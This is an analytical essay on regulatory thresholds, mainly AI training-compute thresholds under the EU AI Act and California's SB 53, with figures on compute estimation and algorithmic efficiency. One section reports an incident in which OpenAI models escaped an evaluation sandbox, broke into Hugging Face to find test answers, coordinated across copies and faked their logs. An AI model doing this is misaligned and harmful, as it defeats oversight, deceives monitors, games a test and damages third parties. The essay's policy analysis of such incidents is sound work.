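price = chance of a shortage × cost of being one ton short

Suppose a company must pay €40 for each ton it emits without a permit. A permit is then worth €20 if traders think there is a 50% chance of a shortage, and €2 if they think the chance is 5%. A cap a few per cent lower would have made a shortage almost certain, and the price would have stayed high.

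The market still had some effect before the price collapsed. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what emissions would have been without the market and concluded that governments had issued too many permits but that companies had also cut emissions. While a permit sold for €25, a factory that could cut a ton of emissions for €10 could profit by doing so and selling the unused permit, even if it already had more permits than it needed.

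Governments at first proposed generous limits for 2008 to 2012 as well, but the European Commission cut them by about a tenth and let companies save unused permits for later years. The price recovered to more than €25 in 2008. A recession then cut emissions and left a much bigger surplus than in the first period, yet the price never went back to zero, because companies expected to need the permits eventually. The tighter cap and the right to save permits took effect together, so the recovery cannot be credited to the cap alone. The right to save permits probably did more than the tighter cap to keep the price above zero during the recession.

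### When a new value matters

A company whose plans would take it over a line has three choices. It can cross and bear the consequences, it can change what it does, or it can change only what the regulator measures. If crossing costs *D* a year, the value will last for *T* years, a real change costs *A* and shifting the metric costs *M*, the company makes the real change only when

*A* < *D* × *T* and *A* < *M*

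Suppose redesigning a product costs €3 million and the penalty for crossing the limit is €500,000 a year. A company that expects the limit to last four years keeps its product and pays €2 million in penalties, while one that expects it to last ten years redesigns the product to avoid paying €5 million. If €1 million of relabelling would satisfy the inspector, both companies relabel instead.

The formula applies only if the limit binds, meaning that the company would otherwise have been on the wrong side of it. The carbon cap stopped binding once the surplus was known. The American fuel-economy limit for cars stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon for twenty years while engineers used their advances to increase horsepower. By contrast, the merger threshold moved across a range that included about 2,000 deals a year.

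The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as where it is set. A company that had to report a merger with its main rival risked losing the whole deal, while a bank that passed $50 billion in assets paid about $1 million a year. Both thresholds changed behaviour, but the banks only paused their growth. The capital ratio produced less capital than its designers wanted because the metric was easy to shift. For the same reason, France's 50-employee threshold led more firms to misreport their headcount than to stay small.

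Even a loose limit can be effective if companies expect it to tighten. In the first years of the carbon market, regulated companies filed more low-carbon patents although permits were becoming worthless, perhaps because they expected tighter caps. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argues that a cap that falls predictably encourages long-term investment. Carmakers in the United States faced unpredictable limits, because each new president could reverse the last one's.

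Loosening a limit is different because some of what it permits is hard to undo. If Congress lowered the merger threshold to $15 million, companies that merged while exempt would stay merged, though a bank that had grown past $50 billion could shrink again. A temporary increase in a threshold can therefore have a permanent effect when the conduct it allows is irreversible, and expectations about how long the increase will last hardly matter.

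Several of these results fit Meadows's caveat that a number gains power when it sets off something higher on her list. The merger threshold determines whether the government learns of a deal, and she ranked information flows sixth, well above numbers. The carbon price came close to her picture of a critical point, because a difference of a few per cent made expensive permits worthless.

Her view that such numbers are rare fits regulation less well. Regulators usually set a threshold close to where they expect firms to be, because a limit that no firm is near accomplishes nothing. Such a threshold is in a sensitive range by design, and moving it changes which firms must report, hold capital or submit to inspection. Her estimate does fit limits that drift away from the firms they cover, as the fuel-economy limit did, and limits that officials set without knowing how close firms are to them,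 as in the first carbon market.

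## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Most AI laws with a numeric trigger count training compute. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training takes so many that lawmakers write their limits in powers of ten. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵, or ten million billion billion operations. The American threshold, 10²⁶, dates from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. No model on the market had used that much at the time, according to Maldonado's article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Regulators in older industries, by contrast, usually set limits near firms' existing levels.

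### Why count operations

A government that wants special rules for the most dangerous AI models can't measure danger in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using training compute instead. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so compute is a rough indicator of capability. A company has to plan its chips before training starts, so it knows roughly whether the model will cross the threshold. Outsiders can check the company's compute figure against its hardware and electricity use. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

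Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look. The safeguards each model needs would then depend on tests of the model itself.

There are two ways to work out the count. One uses the model's design:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, for 3.8 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it, although DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the tests its developer published.

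The other method uses the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

Training Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, each of which can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶. They did about a third of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $62 million. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $16 million and one of 10²⁶ roughly $160 million.

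### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

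President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before officials had finished the detailed reporting rules. Three states have since passed laws that use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | Compute line | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests |
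| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar, plus independent evaluation |

New York's law originally covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million and models that a developer had trained on a larger model's outputs. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is the source for the incident deadlines and the Illinois evaluation requirement. It also found that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state.

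The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) blocks some obvious ways to avoid its thresholds. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a developer adds to an earlier model, so a developer cannot stay under the compute threshold by splitting one large run into two. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving the model into a subsidiary.

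The two tests create notches of different sizes. A company above 10²⁶ operations with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only companies above the revenue line face the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below one of the law's thresholds. The compute threshold could produce some bunching, because a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations gives almost the same model as one of 10²⁶. But a company that stopped there could not keep improving the model without crossing the threshold, and one that planned to use ten times as much compute would not cut back to avoid filing reports. The bunching estimator that economists applied to French firms would be of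 little use here, because only a few dozen models are near the threshold and outsiders' compute estimates are too rough to tell 9 × 10²⁵ from 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Developers would have a much stronger incentive to hide training runs, or to find methods that the compute count misses, if crossing a threshold were illegal. Under a disclosure law, a developer that crosses the line pays for paperwork, while under a ban it would have to give up the model. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the proposed maximum.

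### How many models are above the lines

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, the Commission named only two models that it expected the rule to cover, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted in 2024 that the EU's rule would reach many more companies than the American one, which set its threshold at 10²⁶. The model counts support his prediction, since only a few had passed 10²⁶ by June 2025.

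Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶. She cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵.

Far fewer firms than models exceed the threshold, because one company may release several models a year. Brookings expects the California law to apply to only a handful of firms. All these counts rely on outsiders' estimates, because companies seldom publish their training compute. California does not require them to include it in the report they must file for each new model, so a state official would have to ask the developers which models exceed the threshold.

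### The Hugging Face breach

The California law faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were running in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

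Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. A later investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 copies of the models had taken part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The copies had left messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

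OpenAI disclosed all this voluntarily. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

He could have meant the law's definition of an incident or its compute threshold, since either can excuse a company from reporting. The definition covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

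Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the breach against each part of the fourth category and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and little money was lost. New York and Illinois define a critical incident in the same words, so their laws have the same gap.

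The law's exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The case for reporting also became stronger after the hearing. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, but the faked logs suggest they had. A lawyer could now argue that an autonomous cyberattack by models that had deceived their developer shows an increased risk of something worse, though the law does not say how large the increase must be.

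The compute threshold is a much weaker explanation. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and merely encourages them for smaller models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed the bill this way to answer its opponents. The requirement also covers unreleased models, and the state's reporting form has a question about internal use. OpenAI's models were among the most capable in the world, and leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would almost certainly have made no difference. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, a limit based on the type of incident.

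The compute threshold could still matter if a model escaped during training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but the model is covered only once its training has used that much compute. If a model escaped at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, its developer could argue that the law did not yet apply to the model.

### What California proposes to change

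In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the AI law it had supported only after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach without changing the compute threshold.

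Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

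The result was a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each to write its own.
- Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at release.
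- Companies would report more kinds of incident and develop verified ways of shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations would mainly change two of the five parts of a threshold rule, namely who is covered and what they must do. They are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

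Standards for every AI company would remove the notch, but they would apply to thousands of companies that no current law covers. A baseline light enough for a five-person start-up may have little effect on OpenAI. Legislators may therefore still need a threshold to decide which companies face expensive independent testing.

### 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

The dispute over the threshold is mostly about a possible federal law. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses California's definition. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). All three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶.

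Anthropic (2026) proposed a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the same month. To exempt small companies, the rules would apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which would escape most of the duties in California's law.

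| Company | Largest training run | EU | California | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue, spending $60 million on research | 2 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue, spending $1.5 billion on research | 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
| AI company with $5 billion in revenue | 5 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
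| The same company | 8 × 10²⁴ | Only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |

David Sacks, a venture investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, so the threshold would cover developers of much weaker models, and compliance costs would weigh more heavily on small firms than on rich ones.

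Anthropic's proposal already addresses most of Sacks's objection. It covers only companies that meet both tests, so a start-up with $40 million in revenue would have no obligations, however large its model was, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The objection applies better to the EU's rules, which have no revenue test, although developers there can contest the presumption.

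A fixed compliance cost weighs most heavily on companies that have only just passed $500 million in revenue. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.1% for one with $5 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, discusses the same concern about OpenAI's request. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can afford safeguards that might strain a smaller competitor, so their support for rules is partly self-interested. But the proposed rules would also cover them, and their motives don't determine where the threshold should be.

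The main argument for 10²⁵ is that training keeps getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen about 27-fold between October 2023 and December 2026, so an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would now take about 4 × 10²⁴. The slowest rate in their range gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the fastest gives about 5 × 10²³. All three figures are far below the American line, and only the one from the slowest rate is above Anthropic's.

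Over the same three years, the training compute of the leading models rose from below 10²⁶ operations to about 10²⁷. A legislature that wanted to cover a fixed level of ability should therefore have lowered its threshold, while one that wanted to cover only the few most advanced models should have raised it. Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. The California law was written to cover only the most advanced models, since its findings refer to tracking the frontier and sparing the smaller companies behind it.

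A threshold needs to be more precise when crossing it has more serious consequences. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports mandatory disclosure as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If a company only has to publish its safety plans, wrongly including a harmless model does little damage. The same mistake would do more damage under the governor's proposed shutdown power.

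### Who may change the number

The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Biden's order also left it to the Commerce Department to update the American threshold.

In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset it from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power and at the same time raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 now requires a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.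 The department must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that a definition covered it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders could verify it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a choice between a statutory definition, which a legislature enacts, and a regulatory one, which an agency issues. Agencies can usually act faster. Congress left the main merger-reporting limit at $15 million for 25 years, and training compute has grown much faster than merger prices ever did. But agencies can be slow too. American officials knew within about two months that Nvidia's special chips got around their export limit, and took another ten months to change it.

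Rapid changes to a compute threshold make it harder for companies to plan, since a developer preparing a large training run a year ahead needs some confidence that the threshold won't move. Anthropic recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with court oversight and other checks on the agency's discretion. It also suggests that a capability test might eventually have to replace the compute threshold, the kind of change that Bommasani and colleagues advised California to plan for.

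### Relative lines and rules for companies

A threshold tied to the largest training run so far would not need constant revision. Kumar and Manning estimated how many new models would be within a factor of ten of the largest. Their central forecast was 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number forecast to pass any fixed threshold rose every year. The merger-reporting threshold, which rises with national income, works similarly.

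A relative threshold can stop covering a model that has not changed. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, which used 2 × 10²⁷ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is then above the threshold of 2 × 10²⁶. If a competitor completes a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. If the competitor kept its run secret, the model's developer could not have predicted the change. A relative threshold suits a government that has a fixed number of inspectors better than one concerned about a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon.

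Maldonado prefers a definition based on risk-relevant abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would develop and update it. The EU AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and uses the 10²⁵ figure only to presume that a model has them.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies instead of models. They argued that triggers based on a model's characteristics can go out of date quickly, and that American law often regulates companies themselves where risky products change fast, as in finance and insurance. Under their proposal, a large AI developer would have legal duties because of how much it spends on research, regardless of how much compute any one model used.

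The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for company-wide duties, which would cover monitoring, sandboxes and internal use from the start. A company mishandled its own test before one of the models had been released, and the exact compute behind each model had little to do with the failure. California already imposes some of these duties. Large developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

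A spending or revenue threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold led some American banks to slow their growth slightly. AI companies that expect to grow tenfold are even less likely to stay small to avoid filing a few reports. The more serious problem is that these thresholds can miss a small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one it adapted from a larger developer's work. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

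## Whether AI development is moving away from what the compute count measures

A compute threshold is useful only while training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Such a guide can fail even if nobody is trying to evade a rule. Under American fuel-economy limits, for example, carmakers put most of their engineering progress into the size and horsepower that buyers wanted. AI developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, and they would want to do so even if no law mentioned compute.

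### Ability without a larger run

Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Until 2022, for example, developers generally trained models that were too big for the amount of text they used. Smaller models trained on more text performed better for the same compute.

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes answers, and a smaller model (the student) trains on them. The student usually learns more per operation than it would from ordinary web text, because the answers are cleaner and focus on the skills it needs. Somebody has to train the teacher first, so distillation mostly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability.

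Developers can also use more computation when running a model. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and a developer can let a model try the same problem several times. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 20% of its attempts, and an automatic test can identify correct solutions. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, with no change in training compute.

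The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used for generating synthetic training data and for fine-tuning toward the 10²⁵ threshold. California also counts training done after the original run, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

| Source of extra ability | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | No effect on the count | No effect on the count |
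| Further training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Retraining by another company | That company takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | That company is covered, it appears, only if it uses more than 10²⁶ itself |
| Distillation | The student's training and the text generated for it count | The student's training counts |
| Computation when users ask questions | Does not count | Does not count |

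The one-third test comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Llama 3.1 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company that modified it would become responsible for the new version after using about 1.3 × 10²⁵ more. At Llama's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $20 million, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. If a company cannot find out how many operations the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

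Because the test is a proportion, it allows larger modifications as models grow. If a model was trained with 10²⁷ operations, another company could use 3 × 10²⁶ more to modify it without becoming its provider, although a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be far above both the European and American thresholds. The test makes sense if a modification changes a model roughly in proportion to the compute it uses, but a modest amount of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of skill.

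Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found no duty in any of them that depends on inference. Whether a calculation counts therefore depends on its purpose. A model's attempts at practice problems during reinforcement learning add to the compute total, but its attempts at a customer's problem do not. Ansari still thinks training thresholds are worth keeping as a first filter, and Heim and Koessler wanted them used only for that.

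### Claude models below the American line

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with considerably fewer. They included models that had pushed the frontier of AI ability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, summarises his statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first run.

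McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not list the ones below the line. He said only that "most" were, so the largest could be above it. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from chip counts and prices, guessed in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less. He had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ before reinforcement learning, so if his newer guess is right, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high for those versions.

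Part of an error like that can come from guessing the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider needs to know the format as well as how many chips a company used and for how long. The AI laws count every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, whereas the American chip rule multiplies the number of operations by the bit length.

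McCandlish argued that compute reflects the pace of AI progress less accurately than people expected, because much of the recent gain came from algorithms, and progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on them. He said a law that relies on 10²⁶ alone may miss capable models. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. He also restated Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, and said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

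That belief makes the company look good, and nobody outside can check it. According to IT之家, he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data and that publishing its own would hurt it competitively. The basic disclosure is still fairly credible, because giving the public false compute figures while reporting to regulators would be a large risk for a small benefit.

McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. That seemed unlikely when outsiders estimated that the leading models of 2026 used around 10²⁷ operations, but his disclosure makes it more plausible. If Anthropic can build frontier models with less than 10²⁶, OpenAI may have done so too. McCandlish may also know more about the state's reasoning than officials have made public. The law's narrow definition of an incident would still have been an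 obstacle to applying the rules to the breach.

### Looking for a cluster below the lines

McCandlish's figures show how much compute Anthropic's training runs used, but not why. Developers might have kept runs small to avoid legal duties, or they might have needed less compute to get the model they wanted.

Avoidance would cause models to bunch just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, while efficiency would shift the whole distribution down smoothly. A researcher could tell the two apart with accurate compute figures for models on both sides of each threshold, from before and after the laws. They could also check for a similar gap at 3 × 10²⁵, where no law sets a threshold.

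Nobody appears to have published such a study. The nearest thing to a dataset is Epoch AI's list of models that probably used at least 10²⁵ operations. In mid-2025 it had 33 entries, 25 of them with numerical estimates.

| Estimated training compute | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 to 10 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 2 |

The list contains no cluster just below 10²⁶. The nearest model below is OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and the nearest above is Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the European line, although developers avoiding the line would leave that range empty. But the list leaves out models below 10²⁵, so we can't tell from it whether many more stopped just short. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below the line but might be above it.

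The estimates are also too rough to show reliably which models exceed 10²⁵ operations. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The start-up Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI instead assumed 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount used by the model's predecessor, because the new model performed better.

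Inferring compute from test scores assumes a steady relation between compute and ability. Substitution changes that relation, which is a worse problem here than noise. A developer that reached a high score with half the usual compute would appear on the list as having used the usual amount. Epoch AI was aware of this problem and chose not to use the method for reasoning models or for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

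The list also dates from before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and before California passed its law. Regulators will not necessarily have better data, because developers have no duty to notify the Commission about models that stop at 9 × 10²⁴. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European and American thresholds have depended on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

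If bunching appears, it will probably be at the European line of 10²⁵ operations rather than the American line of 10²⁶. If the legal duties cost a developer $5 million, they would add almost a third to the cost of a run at the European line, but only about 3% at the American one. Developers near the European line, such as the French company Mistral, are also smaller than those near the American line, which have billions of dollars to spend.

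### Timing and motives

Efficiency gains began long before a government set the first compute threshold in October 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues based their estimate of algorithmic progress on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. April 2024 was six months after Biden's order and four months after EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold. The timing alone would fit a response to the rules, but the acceleration also roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, which both the EU and California count towards their compute totals. A developer trying to stay below a threshold would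 therefore gain nothing by moving its effort to reinforcement learning. The faster progress also continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Cost is a simpler explanation. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters per token and handles a quadrillion tokens a month, which is realistic for a large AI company. That takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, four times the training compute at which duties begin under California's law. An algorithm that gave the same quality with half the parameters would save 2 × 10²⁶ operations every month, which any company would want whether or not a law applied.

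Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At Llama's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 1.6% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have paid for larger runs, but it evidently preferred to spend most of the money on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so hardware and software for inference have been improving quickly too.

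Companies' stated motives, though weak evidence, also suggest that compute thresholds have not kept models small. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remark on his blog. No American law with a compute threshold was in force at the time, so neither Sonnet 3.7's modest size nor the plan to build bigger models was a reaction to one. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, which it would be unlikely to do if it had kept its models small to escape the law. Its support for a lower threshold may be partly self-interested, but that gives no reason to think the rule shaped its models.

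The American limits on chip exports probably pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but no comparable case exists for the thresholds in AI laws. Cost and technology are enough to explain what McCandlish described, and there is no direct evidence that a compute threshold contributed.

### How long a fixed number lasts

How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers disagree widely about the rate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

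months = 12 / log₁₀(*r*)

A tenfold fall is a convenient unit because the American threshold is ten times the European one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same level of ability at different dates and found a median yearly fall of about tenfold. The highest well-known figure comes from a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

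| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 40 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6-fold | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 12 months |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 60-fold | 7 months |

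The two highest estimates deserve the least weight. Individual comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls its method "quite unreliable". In the discussion under the 60-fold post, a critic objected that two large models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, drove the result. The reply was that removing Grok 3 still left a fall of 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000-fold, in one group of models. A fall that large is better evidence of noise in the data than of progress.

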